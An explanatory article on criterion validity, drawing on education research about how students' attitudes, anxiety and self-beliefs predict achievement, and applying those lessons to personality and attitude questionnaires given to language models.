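# Do Language Models' Answers to Attitude Questionnaires Predict Their Behaviour? Criterion Validity from Education Research to AI

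## What is criterion validity, and what would it require of a questionnaire given to a language model?

Criterion validity is the degree to which scores on a test or questionnaire correlate with a separately measured outcome. Psychologists and education researchers look for it because questionnaires collect self-reports, which are people's own answers about their attitudes, traits, abilities or habits, and even honest answers may not predict anything. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of questionnaire to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and described the models as agreeable, anxious or conscientious based on their answers. To assess criterion validity, researchers would have to check whether those answers are related to what the models do. Education researchers have long asked the same question about pupils, and their examples are simpler.

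### A mathematics anxiety scale in Qatar

Megreya, Al-Emadi and Moustafa (2023), in *The Arabic version of the modified-abbreviated math anxiety scale*, tested their Arabic translation of an English questionnaire on 731 pupils in grades 7 to 10 in Qatar. The pupils rated how anxious they would feel in nine situations, such as thinking about a mathematics test the day before it. Each rating ran from 1 (low anxiety) to 5 (high anxiety), and the nine ratings added up to one score. As one check on the translation, the researchers compared these scores with the pupils' marks in school mathematics exams. The correlation was -.41, so pupils with higher anxiety tended to have lower marks.

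A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. The sign gives the direction, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. Since .41 squared is about .17, anxiety scores and marks shared about 17% of their variance. The other 83% of the variation in marks went with other things, from teaching to luck on the day. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two of these pupils at random, the more anxious one will have the lower mark about 63 times in 100. That is better than chance, but too weak to justify putting a child in a remedial class because of an anxiety score.

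Marks are a useful check on a mathematics anxiety scale partly because the theories lead to the same prediction. Some psychologists hold that anxiety damages performance, for instance by taking up working memory, and others hold that poor performance makes pupils anxious. Either way the correlation should be negative, and a scale with no relation to marks would be hard to defend as a measure of mathematics anxiety. The marks also came from exams set by teachers, whereas every other measure in the study was a questionnaire that the same pupils filled in. A pupil's habit of ticking high or low numbers therefore could not affect the mark.

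Exam marks were an imperfect criterion because different teachers wrote the exams and many marks bunched at the top or bottom of the range, which the researchers list as a limitation. When Megreya and colleagues held test anxiety, science anxiety and general anxiety constant, the relation between mathematics anxiety and mathematics marks shrank to about -.21 for both girls and boys. Oddly, science anxiety then had a stronger relation to mathematics marks, at around -.3. So a good part of the -.41 probably reflects unease about school subjects generally rather than about mathematics in particular.

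### The terms

An attitude scale is a set of statements that respondents rate, usually from 1 to 5, with the ratings combined into one score. The anxiety scale is an attitude scale in this broad sense. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent scores across items, occasions or raters. Researchers usually measure consistency across items with Cronbach's alpha. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on building scales, explains alpha as the average of the consistency estimates obtained by splitting the items into two halves in every possible way and checking how well the halves agree. A value of 1 would be perfect, and Megreya and colleagues, using a closely related index called omega, found .90 to .93 depending on the grade. A criterion is the separately measured outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the investigator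 gives people a test, gets an "independent criterion measure" for the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. The correlation is evidence of predictive validity if the criterion is measured after the test, and of concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. Construct validity is the broader matter of whether a score measures some attribute, such as anxiety, that no single outcome defines.

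The Qatari result does not quite fit these definitions. Megreya and colleagues call it concurrent validity, but the marks came from the semester before the questionnaire. Pupils may well have known their marks when they rated their anxiety, and low marks could have made them more anxious. The correlation of -.41 is therefore not evidence that the scale can predict future marks.

The difference between a criterion and a construct matters a great deal when the respondent is a language model. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating palms. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires other evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. Much of the argument about questionnaires for models concerns constructs,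 such as whether a program can have a personality or an attitude. Criterion validity is a more modest requirement, and researchers can test it without settling that argument. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on the block test predicts something that matters on the job.

### Reliability without validity

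A reliability of .90 is weak evidence that a scale measures something. The psychologist Maul showed this in experiments that Arias (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, repeated and extended. Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with a nonsense word, so that respondents rated statements like "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The reliability (alpha) was .91. Maul then tried items made of meaningless placeholder Latin, and then items with no words, only a number. Alpha was .96 both times.

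Arias found two explanations. In the first run, with 610 people, alpha was .92 for the gavagai items, and 81% of the respondents said they had given the word a meaning, often "intelligence" or "personality". Anyone who settles on a meaning will rate eight near-copies of one statement consistently. Among those who had given it no meaning, alpha fell to .55. In a second study, 548 people rated themselves on seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", and alpha was .89. Some respondents seemed to stick to the middle of the scale, some to disagree with everything, and some to answer more or less at random. People carry habits like these from one item to the next, and researchers cannot use the statistics to distinguish them from a stable trait.

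*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which some models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", some agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and some consistently preferred high or low ratings. A model with a steady preference can be extremely consistent for reasons unrelated to the content of the items.

A correlation with a second questionnaire is not much of a safeguard either. In Maul's data the gavagai scale correlated .41 with the real intelligence scale, the same size as the correlation between anxiety and marks in Qatar. Arias found a correlation of .54, and .21 even among people who had attached no meaning to the word. Cronbach and Meehl's word "independent" is important because, when the same respondents fill in both measures in the same format, part of any correlation may come from how they fill in forms.

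### How measurement error weakens a correlation

A weak correlation has an innocent explanation too. If either measure is noisy, the correlation that researchers observe will be smaller than the one between the things they are trying to measure. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose a trait and a behaviour truly correlate at .50, the questionnaire has a reliability of .90 and the behavioural task has a reliability of .40. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, or .50 × √(.90 × .40) = .30. Measurement error alone therefore reduces the shared variance from 25% to 9%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as .60.

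These reliabilities are realistic. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students twice, about three weeks apart, and found reliabilities between .70 and .91 for the scales of an impulsivity questionnaire. The students also had to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Conflicting arrows slowed them down, but the size of this slowdown had a reliability of only .40 in one sample and .57 in another. Hedge and colleagues point out that such tasks make good experiments because nearly everyone shows the effect to a similar degree, which also makes the tasks poor at ranking people. The same difficulty would arise if twenty language models all refused a dangerous request, because refusals that don't vary cannot correlate with anything.

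Researchers can reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by .60 to recover the .50, but they should treat this correction with caution. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true value was .80, but the corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also makes little difference to a value near zero. With these reliabilities, .05 becomes .08. Finally, the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If one response habit affects both, as it probably did among the people who saw no meaning in "gavagai", the observed correlation can be too high even before it is corrected.

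### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles and websites. In post-training, its developers then use human-written examples and human feedback to adjust it so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Most public chatbots have gone through both phases.

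Post-training makes a large difference to how consistently models answer questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave personality inventories to 18 models. For one pretrained-only model from Google, alpha ranged from -.55 to .67 (it can be negative when answers to items that should agree tend to conflict). A post-trained model of the same family and size averaged in the mid to high .90s. Ye and colleagues cite work in which pretrained-only models gave the more consistent answers to value-laden questions. But on personality scales, at least, coherent answers seem to come largely from post-training.

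To give a questionnaire to a language model, a researcher puts an item into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input, along with an instruction and an answer scale. Serapio-García and colleagues used an elaborate form of this procedure. Their prompt first told the model to respond in a way that matched a short self-description, for example of somebody who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. It then gave a statement, such as "I value cooperation over competition", and asked the model to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately it "describes you". They combined 50 self-descriptions with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale, which made 1,250 versions of each of the 419 items, or 523,750 answers per model. Each item was in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, as they can when a pupil answers nine items on one sheet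 of paper.

Researchers commonly obtain a model's answer in one of two ways. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer, "1" to "5", as the next token (piece of text), and took the most probable. Other researchers let the model write a reply and extract the number. With this second method, the answer can change from one run to the next, depending partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model uses less probable tokens. If the model always takes the most probable token, thirty repetitions of one prompt yield thirty identical answers, which look perfectly reliable but provide no more information than one answer. So researchers sample with some randomness, reword the prompt, or both. They then score the answers as they would for pupils, by reversing the ratings on items that point the other way and adding up or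 averaging all the ratings.

When a language model answers a questionnaire, it is not obvious who the respondents are, as it would be in a classroom. Serapio-García and colleagues treated 1,250 versions of the prompt as something like 1,250 people, although a single model answered them all while playing different characters, or personas. A correlation across such versions is a within-model correlation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items 30 times each to 25 models and compared the models with one another, which yields a between-model correlation. A within-model correlation mostly shows whether a model can play many characters coherently, so someone choosing between two chatbots with no assigned characters needs a between-model correlation.

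### What can serve as the outcome

Serapio-García and colleagues report criterion validity, and they rate much of it as good or excellent for the larger post-trained models. However, their criteria were 11 other questionnaires that the same model answered with the same personas. For example, conscientiousness scores correlated .74 with the importance that the largest Google model gave to achievement on a values questionnaire. Psychologists often compare questionnaires in this way with people. For a model it is weak evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing which descriptions of a person belong together can reproduce the pattern from that knowledge alone. The researchers offer a similar hypothesis, that the abilities behind language understanding also help the models connect traits with related content. In a separate experiment, which comes closer to a test of behaviour,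 the assigned personality affected the social-media posts that a model wrote.

An independent criterion for a model has to come from something it does other than rate itself. The simplest is accuracy on a task, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves. The researcher can score the answers against a key and add problems until the score is stable, though the score will be inflated if the problems were in the training data. A second option is to record choices. If a model has rated itself as cautious, the researcher could give it a series of gambles and count how often it takes the safe one. The third is to collect ordinary written replies and have people, or other models, rate them. Contreras gathered 2,500 samples of text and had 151 people rate them. The questionnaire had an alpha of at least .930 on all five of its scales, but its average correlation with the human ratings was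 .09.

Ratings and behavioural tasks need checking as much as questionnaires do. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an otherwise easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating is any better than the test it is supposed to validate. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that a behavioural task predicted outcomes less well than questionnaires did in a sample of pupils from low-income French schools, and that the best predictor was a questionnaire that teachers filled in. One reason researchers give for such results is that a questionnaire covers typical behaviour over a long period, while a task captures one occasion and often a person's best effort.

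*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports are cheap to collect and could replace expensive sets of behavioural tests, but only if they reliably predict behaviour. To test this, the questionnaire and the behavioural task should normally be given in separate sessions. A session is one conversation, in which the model can see everything that came before. A model that can see its questionnaire answers while it does the task may simply act consistently with them.

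"Behaviour" here covers both ability and conduct. A statement like "I am good at mathematics" concerns ability, and the natural criterion is a test with right answers, on which the model should do as well as it can. "I admit it when I do not know something" concerns conduct, meaning what the model usually does when nobody has told it what is being tested. Conduct has no answer key, so researchers have to decide what counts as admitting ignorance, assemble situations in which it could happen, and show that different raters would score it the same way. A model's answers might predict its test scores well and its conduct badly, or the reverse, so evidence that they predict one is not evidence that they predict the other.

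The mathematics anxiety scale fits neither description exactly. Its items concern a feeling, but its scores predict an ability, and a pupil who reports dreading every test and then gets top marks has not said anything false. When a model rates itself as sparing with disclaimers, however, a researcher can count them and may find that the rating is false. A correlation would not necessarily reveal this. If 25 models all understate their disclaimers by the same amount, their self-reports still rank them perfectly, and r is 1.

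## How well do students' attitudes and self-beliefs predict their achievement?

The correlation of -.41 between mathematics anxiety and exam marks in Qatar is stronger than most correlations between questionnaire scores and achievement. Education researchers have measured such correlations in thousands of studies, and meta-analyses have averaged the results, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Most of the averages lie between .1 and .4, ignoring the sign. They tend to be higher for questions about how good pupils think they are at a subject than for questions about how much they like or value it.

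### Liking, valuing and fearing a subject

*Assessing the relationship between attitude toward mathematics and achievement in mathematics* (Ma and Kishor, 1997) combined 113 studies. Other researchers usually quote its average correlation as about .12, which would mean that attitude and achievement shared between 1% and 2% of their variance. The relationship varied with pupils' grade and ethnic background, sample size and selection, and publication date, but did not differ significantly by gender.

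The studies may not all have been measuring the same thing. In *A Systematic Review of Secondary Students' Attitudes Towards Mathematics*, Wen and Dubé (2022) reviewed 95 studies and found that only 20 defined "attitude". Some definitions covered only liking or disliking mathematics. Others added beliefs about its usefulness or about one's own ability, or a willingness to spend more time on it. Wen and Dubé also sorted the results by component. Correlations with achievement ranged from .11 to .30 for the perceived value of mathematics, and from .21 to .76 for mathematics self-concept, a pupil's general judgement of their own ability in the subject. An average over scales that mix these components is hard to interpret.

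*The Relationship Between Attitude Toward Science and Academic Achievement in Science* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2021) combined 132 correlations from 37 studies with 1,042,537 pupils, about half of whom came from a single study. The average correlation between attitude and achievement was .248. By component, it was .167 for the belief that science is valuable to society, .205 for interest in science, and .314 for science self-efficacy, the belief that one can do well at science and its tasks.

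Schoenherr, Schukajlow and Pekrun (2025), in *Emotions in mathematics learning*, found something similar among emotions. Enjoyment of mathematics correlated .247 with achievement and boredom -.187, while pride correlated .344 and hopelessness -.378. Pride and hopelessness both involve a judgement about how one is doing, so asking about them comes close to asking about marks. Anger fits this explanation less well, since it also correlated more strongly with achievement (-.322) than enjoyment or boredom did.

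Mathematics anxiety has the most consistent correlation with achievement. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety toward mathematics and achievement* (Ma, 1999) averaged 26 studies of school pupils and found a correlation of -.27. *High math anxiety is associated with lower math achievement across 90 countries* (Brunner, Preckel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual answers and test scores from 452 representative samples of students and adults, collected between 1980 and 2022, and found an average correlation of -.26.

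The correlations behind these averages vary a good deal. *The Relationship Between Math Anxiety and Math Performance*, a meta-analysis of 49 articles, reports an average correlation of -.32, with -.21 in Europe and -.41 in Asia. The 13 samples that used the Abbreviated Math Anxiety Scale, on which the Qatari questionnaire is based, averaged -.23. The correlation in Qatar was therefore much stronger than that scale usually produces.

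How achievement was measured may be part of the reason. Ma found smaller correlations in studies that used standardized tests than in studies that used teachers' grades or tests written by the researchers, and the Qatari marks came from exams set by teachers. Mao and colleagues found the same difference for science attitudes, which correlated .304 with grades and other unstandardized measures but .211 with standardized tests. Pupils probably form their attitudes partly in response to the grades they see all year, whereas they may never learn how they did on an international test.

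### What the international surveys found

These averages can be too high if journals prefer clear results. In the science data, correlations averaged .260 in journal articles and .122 in dissertations. However, there were only five dissertations, and other checks found no sign of bias. For mathematics anxiety, Ma found weaker relations in published studies than in unpublished ones. The large international school surveys largely avoid this problem, because researchers can analyse every question the pupils answered, whether or not the result is interesting.

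The two best-known surveys are the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds, and the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS). In both, pupils take tests and fill in questionnaires. *Non-Cognitive Predictors* (Stankov and Lee, 2025) reviews an analysis of 69 variables from the two surveys, 45 from PISA and 24 from TIMSS. "Non-cognitive" refers to characteristics other than ability and knowledge, such as motivation, personality and family background. Of the 69 variables, 56 correlated below .20 with mathematics achievement. These included variables that one might expect to matter, such as interest in mathematics, valuing it, perseverance, a sense of belonging at school, time spent on homework and support from the teacher.

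Family socio-economic status and pupils' beliefs about their own ability predicted achievement better. Pupils' views of their school's safety and discipline only just passed the threshold, at .21.

The threshold is debatable. Stankov and Lee adapted a scheme by the psychologists Funder and Ozer, who call a correlation of .10 small, .20 medium, .30 large and .40 very large. In the adapted version, everything up to .20 counts as small, and the variables below that line are listed under the heading "ignorable". That heading would cover a correlation of .19, which is nearly medium on Funder and Ozer's scheme.

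Measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the weakness of these correlations. If a questionnaire scale has a reliability of .80 and the mathematics test has one of .90, the correction described in the previous section raises a correlation of .20 to only .24.

### Personality

Many psychologists describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues included Big Five questionnaires among the inventories they gave to language models. Stankov and Lee report meta-analytic correlations with academic achievement of .20 for conscientiousness and .13 for openness, and close to zero for agreeableness (.06), extraversion (.01) and neuroticism (-.02). Intelligence tests had an average correlation of .34 in the same body of research and .54 in another meta-analysis.

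How well conscientiousness predicts achievement also depends on how achievement is measured. It correlated .23 with school grades but only .11 with test scores in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A careful pupil can earn a better grade by handing in every piece of homework, but this helps less in a one-off test.

Stankov and Lee are also unimpressed by a recent survey from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA. The survey measured 15 "social and emotional skills", most of them versions of Big Five traits, among 15-year-olds in 16 countries. Only achievement motivation reached Stankov and Lee's threshold, with a coefficient of .201. The next highest were persistence at .153 and curiosity at .144.

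Stankov and Lee's reading of this survey seems too harsh, because they apply the same .20 threshold to its regression coefficients as to ordinary correlations. The regressions included all 15 skills at once, so each coefficient reflects what one skill adds when the other 14 are held constant. Persistence, self-control and responsibility overlap, and a regression divides whatever they have in common among them. A skill with a coefficient of .153 might well have a higher correlation with achievement when taken alone.

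Grit, a combination of perseverance and steady interests, became popular in the 2010s partly because the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues argued that it predicted outstanding academic performance better than intelligence did. *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race* (Rost and Feng, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only .17 between overall grit scores and students' average grades. Perseverance alone correlated more strongly with grades (.26), but steadiness of interests (.10) lowered the overall correlation. Perseverance also correlated .83 with conscientiousness, so it is doubtful that researchers had found a new trait.

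### Why self-beliefs do better

Stankov and Lee arrange four self-beliefs by how closely they are related to achievement, mostly using results from their own studies.

| Self-belief | What the pupil is asked | Correlation with achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concept | Whether statements such as "I am good at math" are true of them | .26 |
| Test anxiety | How much they worry about tests and dread failing | -.36 |
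| Self-efficacy | Whether they could do a particular task, such as solving 3x + 5 = 17 | .30 to .45 |
| Confidence rating | How sure they are, from 0 to 100%, that the answer they have just given is correct | .45 to .65 |

The order follows how specific the questions are, except for test anxiety, which is more of a feeling than a judgement. Self-concept items are about a whole subject, self-efficacy items about a type of task and confidence ratings about one answer. Stankov and Lee call this pattern the "predictability gradient".

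Other meta-analyses support their range for self-efficacy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the relationship between self-efficacy, social support, academic anxiety, and academic outcomes*, found an average correlation of .354. They covered 59 studies and 49,072 students, though not every study measured self-efficacy. Results varied widely between studies, and one study of geography found only .09. Weißenfels, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Linking academic buoyancy and math achievement in secondary school students*, cite an earlier meta-analysis by Richardson and colleagues with an average of .31.

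*Who am I?* (Jansen, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), the broadest summary, covers self-beliefs of every kind and combines 105 meta-analyses, based on more than 8,500 studies of children and adolescents. The relation between self-beliefs and achievement was a standardized difference of 0.66, which converts to a correlation of roughly .31.

Older evidence indicates that specific questions predict achievement better than general ones. An early meta-analysis by Hansford and Hattie, which Rost and Feng describe, found that achievement correlated .18 with general self-concept and .42 with self-concept of ability, or about 3% and 18% of shared variance. A pupil's general opinion of herself may depend on things that have little to do with exams, such as her friends or how well she plays football.

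Studies that separate the school subjects find the same thing in more detail. Rost and Feng describe a series of studies with eleven samples of adolescents and six subjects. When self-concept and grade concerned the same subject, the typical correlation ranged from .49 (biology) to .62 (mathematics). It was between .33 and .41 for a general academic self-concept, and between .10 and .23 when the self-concept and the grade concerned different subjects. The last comparison makes some other explanations less likely. If the high correlations arose only because cheerful pupils tick high numbers and also get good grades, it would hardly matter which subject the items mentioned.

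These results make the order in the table less certain. According to Rost and Feng, self-concept predicts achievement at least as well as self-efficacy when both questionnaires are about the same school subject. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of .43 between mathematics self-concept and mathematics achievement, well above the .26 in the table. Part of the gap probably comes from how achievement was measured, since self-concept is more closely related to teachers' grades than to standardized test scores. International data are harder to interpret because pupils in different countries may judge themselves by different standards.

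PISA dropped its self-concept items in 2022 after 20 years, reportedly because they overlapped with self-efficacy and were less strongly related to achievement. That may have been sensible for PISA, but it doesn't show that self-concept predicts how pupils do at school less well than self-efficacy does.

Rost and Feng's study suggests that measuring self-concept can make other questionnaires redundant. They gave 791 Chinese adolescents scales for self-concept, conscientiousness, enjoyment of thinking, perseverance and steadiness of interest, with separate versions for Chinese, mathematics and English. The pupils' sex alone accounted for 2% of the variance in Chinese grades, none in mathematics and 8% in English. Sex and self-concept together accounted for 7%, 16% and 32%. Adding the other four scales did not raise these figures.

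### The special case of confidence ratings

Confidence ratings have the highest correlations in the table, but pupils give them after working on a test question, and researchers then compare them with results from the same test. A pupil who guessed knows that she guessed, which a questionnaire filled in a week earlier could not capture. The gradient therefore mixes the effect of how specific the self-report question is with the effect of having already attempted the task.

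To separate pupils' general confidence from their sense of how a test went, researchers could use confidence on one test to predict scores on another. Stankov and Lee report that people who are confident on one test tend to be confident on others, even in different subjects, so the ratings partly reflect a general habit of being sure or unsure. They also report that confidence improves the prediction of achievement only slightly when cognitive test scores are already known. This suggests that most of the strong correlation between confidence and scores comes from pupils noticing how the test went.

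A high correlation between confidence ratings and correct answers does not mean that the ratings are accurate. Researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence rating. Someone who is 80% sure on average and gets 65% right is overconfident by 15 points. People typically think they have solved more problems than they have.

### Whether beliefs affect marks or marks affect beliefs

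A correlation of .35 does not show that schools could raise marks by raising self-belief, because self-belief would be related to future achievement even if it had no effect on it. Pupils know their past marks, and a pupil who has done well in mathematics for five years has good reason to say that she is good at it. Her past marks also predict her future marks, because ability, study habits and family circumstances change little from one year to the next.

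Suppose, for example, that this year's marks correlate .40 with self-belief and .80 with next year's marks, and that self-belief has no effect on marks. If self-belief and next year's marks are linked only through this year's marks, they would still correlate at .40 × .80 = .32, which is about what the meta-analyses find.

To get around this, researchers need to follow pupils over time and compare those who started at the same level. Valentine, DuBois and Cooper (2004) combined studies that did so and found that, after controlling for initial achievement, self-beliefs predicted later achievement with an average coefficient of .08. If two pupils start with equal achievement but their self-beliefs differ by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), we should expect their later achievement to differ by .08 standard deviations, or 8 points on a test with a standard deviation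 of 100. The effect was larger when the self-belief was about school, and when belief and achievement concerned the same subject.

So self-belief probably influences achievement, but much less than the simple correlations suggest. Even the .08 could be too high, because pupils who are more confident than their marks warrant may differ in other ways, such as having a parent who helps them. It could also be too low if early self-belief had already raised the initial marks, because holding those marks constant would then remove part of its effect.

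Jansen and colleagues found that programmes that try to raise pupils' self-beliefs raised them by about half a standard deviation. This means that pupils' answers about themselves can change, but it doesn't establish whether their marks improve as a result.

Brunner and colleagues describe anxiety and achievement as affecting each other, but the two may also have common causes. *Genetic factors underlie the association between anxiety, attitudes and performance in mathematics* reports both ordinary correlations and genetic correlations, which estimate how far the same genetic differences affect two traits. The ordinary correlations between mathematics anxiety and nearly all the other mathematics measures, including attitudes and exam scores, were between -.31 and -.45, and the genetic ones were between -.67 and -.75. Many of the same genetic differences therefore seem to be involved in anxiety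 and in the other measures. But a causal effect could also produce a strong genetic correlation, if genetic differences make some pupils better at mathematics and their success then makes them less anxious.

A questionnaire can have good criterion validity even if none of this is resolved. If self-concept is mostly a record of past marks, it will still predict future marks, but measuring it won't be very useful to a school that already has the past ones.

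### When a small correlation matters

Suppose 1,000 pupils are divided into two equal groups by their conscientiousness scores. If conscientiousness correlates .20 with achievement and both follow a bell curve, about 282 of the 500 more conscientious pupils will be in the top half for achievement, compared with about 218 of the other 500. A difference of that size might matter to a ministry planning a national programme, provided that the relation is causal. But a teacher learns very little about how one pupil will do, because knowing that the pupil is in the more conscientious group only raises the chance of a top-half result from 50% to 56%.

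Some researchers think that critics have underrated non-cognitive measures. Stankov and Lee describe a dispute that began when the economist Lex Borghans and his colleagues argued that these measures, including Big Five scales, are good predictors of grades and school achievement. Zisman and Ganzach replied, calling the claim that personality matters more than intelligence "greatly exaggerated" in their paper's title. The figures above support Zisman and Ganzach on school achievement, but personality can be worth measuring even if it predicts achievement less well than intelligence does.

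Conscientiousness helps predict achievement beyond what intelligence tests measure. Rost and Feng cite meta-analyses in which it was related to achievement largely independently of intelligence. They also cite a study of British school-leaving exams in which pupils' intelligence was the best predictor. Conscientiousness came second, well ahead of the family's socio-economic status, which is a fairly strong result for a short questionnaire.

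Family background is a useful comparison, since hardly anyone thinks it is irrelevant to education. Stankov and Lee cite two meta-analyses of the correlation between socio-economic status and achievement. The average was .29 in the first and .22 in the more recent one. PISA's combined index of status correlates more strongly with achievement, at .40. Conscientiousness correlates .20 with achievement, and anyone who dismisses it because that figure is low would need to explain why .22 is acceptable for socio-economic status.

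Stankov and Lee suggest that weak scales might also predict achievement better when combined, as the components of socio-economic status do. The gain depends on how strongly the scales correlate with one another. If four unrelated scales each correlate .15 with achievement, their sum correlates .30. If the four scales correlate .50 with one another, their sum correlates only .19. Conscientiousness, persistence and self-control are probably closer to the second case. The grit scale predicted achievement less well than one of its two parts.

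The last argument for non-cognitive measures is that school achievement may be the wrong criterion for them. Stankov and Lee accept that a trait with little relation to mathematics scores could still predict health, well-being or success in business. But this has to be tested separately for each outcome, and one test they report was discouraging. Among people in midlife, openness correlated .15 with education, and all other correlations between a Big Five trait and education or pay were below .10.

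## Why can the same attitude scale point one way within a country and the other way between countries?

Most of the correlations in the previous section come from comparing individual pupils, usually in the same country. Comparing whole countries often gives the opposite result. Countries whose pupils report better attitudes towards a subject tend to have lower average scores in it, a pattern that education researchers call the attitude-achievement paradox.

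Van de Gaer and colleagues (2012), in *The reference group effect*, analysed PISA 2006 science results from 353,403 students in 13,886 schools across 53 countries. Within schools, students with a higher science self-concept tended to score higher in science, though the strength of this relation varied considerably by country. The relation was negative between schools and between countries.

Kyllonen, Burrus and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Cultural Comparative Questionnaire Issues*, a paper for PISA's questionnaire experts, give both kinds of correlation with mathematics scores for PISA 2003. These are some of them:

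| What pupils reported | Within countries | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in mathematics | .16 | -.74 |
| Mathematics self-concept | .34 | -.20 |
| Mathematics self-efficacy | .49 | .45 |
| Mathematics anxiety | -.33 | -.57 |
| Liking for competitive learning | .07 | -.65 |
| Liking for co-operative learning | -.01 | -.51 |

Finland, Japan and Korea had high scores and little interest in mathematics, while Brazil, Indonesia and Tunisia had low scores and a lot of interest. The newest round has a similar pattern. According to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*, students in education systems with below-average proficiency tend to report more engagement (curiosity, perseverance, goal setting and help seeking). But among systems with average or better proficiency, engagement is above average in some and below average in others.

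### How both results can be true

Suppose that three pupils in each of two countries rate their attitude towards mathematics from 1 to 5 and take the same test.

| | Attitudes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 3, 4 | 520, 540, 560 |
| Country B | 3, 4, 5 | 420, 440, 460 |

In both countries, each extra point of attitude goes with 20 extra points on the test, so the correlation within each country is +1. But country B has the higher average attitude (4 against 3) and the lower average score (440 against 540), so the relation between the country averages is negative. If we pool all six pupils, the correlation is about -.23.

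A within-group correlation uses each pupil's distance from their own group's average, and a between-group correlation uses only the group averages. The pooled correlation mixes the two. To find its sign, we multiply each pupil's distance from the overall average attitude by their distance from the overall average score, then add up the six products. The differences within the countries contribute +80 to this sum and the difference between the countries contributes -150. The total is -70, so the pooled correlation is negative even though the relation is perfectly positive in both countries.

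It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from the country averages that pupils who dislike mathematics do better at it. A positive correlation among pupils also does not mean that the country with the keenest pupils has the best results.

Now suppose that pupils in country A rate themselves more strictly, each giving a rating one point lower than a pupil in country B with the same attitude would. If we add the point back, the attitudes are 3, 4 and 5 in both countries. The correlation within each country is still +1, but the countries no longer differ in average attitude, and the pooled correlation rises to .31. Shifting all of a country's ratings by the same amount doesn't change the correlation within that country, so a strong within-country correlation is no evidence that one country's ratings are comparable with another's.

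### Comparison with schoolmates

Pupils may well apply different standards to themselves, because they judge their ability partly against the people around them. A pupil of average ability can feel good at mathematics in a weak school and bad at it in a strong one, which psychologists call the big-fish-little-pond effect. *Three Paradoxical Effects on Academic Self-Concept Across Countries, Schools, and Students* reports this effect for 485,490 students in 68 countries. High average achievement in a student's school lowered mathematics self-concept, as did high average achievement in the student's country. Repeating a grade raised it, presumably because it puts a pupil among younger classmates. Van de Gaer and colleagues also found that the negative relation between a school's average achievement and its pupils' self-concept was larger in countries with more selective schools.

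The wording of the questions matters. "I am good at mathematics" invites a comparison, whereas a self-efficacy item asks whether the pupil could do a particular task. Kyllonen and colleagues suggest this is why self-efficacy correlated positively with achievement both within and between countries. Another example comes from PISA 2025. In 59 countries and economies, the share of students who felt more curious than most people they know rose between 2022 and 2025, while most other signs of curiosity fell. The OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning* points out that students answer this item by comparing themselves with others. A student can become more curious than most of their friends without changing, because the friends have lost interest in learning.

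Reference bias is error that arises when respondents judge themselves by different standards. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, looked for it in three studies of self-regulation among 229,685 adolescents. Self-regulation includes grit, self-control and conscientiousness.

The first study used 206,589 final-year students at 562 Mexican high schools that were in a national sample in both 2012 and 2013, so the researchers could compare two year groups at the same school. Students with better grades rated themselves higher in grit (a standardized coefficient of .43). Among students with the same grades, those whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves lower (-.25). Students reported their own grades, and the schoolmates' effect was much smaller when the researchers used standardized test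 scores instead (-.09 for mathematics and -.07 for reading).

The second study used official timetables to identify which of 21,818 students in one US school district shared classes. Students rated themselves slightly less conscientious if their classmates had better grades (-.06), but the grades of schoolmates who shared no academic class with them made no detectable difference. The researchers also asked students how long someone had worked if they claimed to have done "a lot of homework" on a weeknight. Students with higher-achieving classmates gave longer times (.23), which is direct evidence that students' standards differ.

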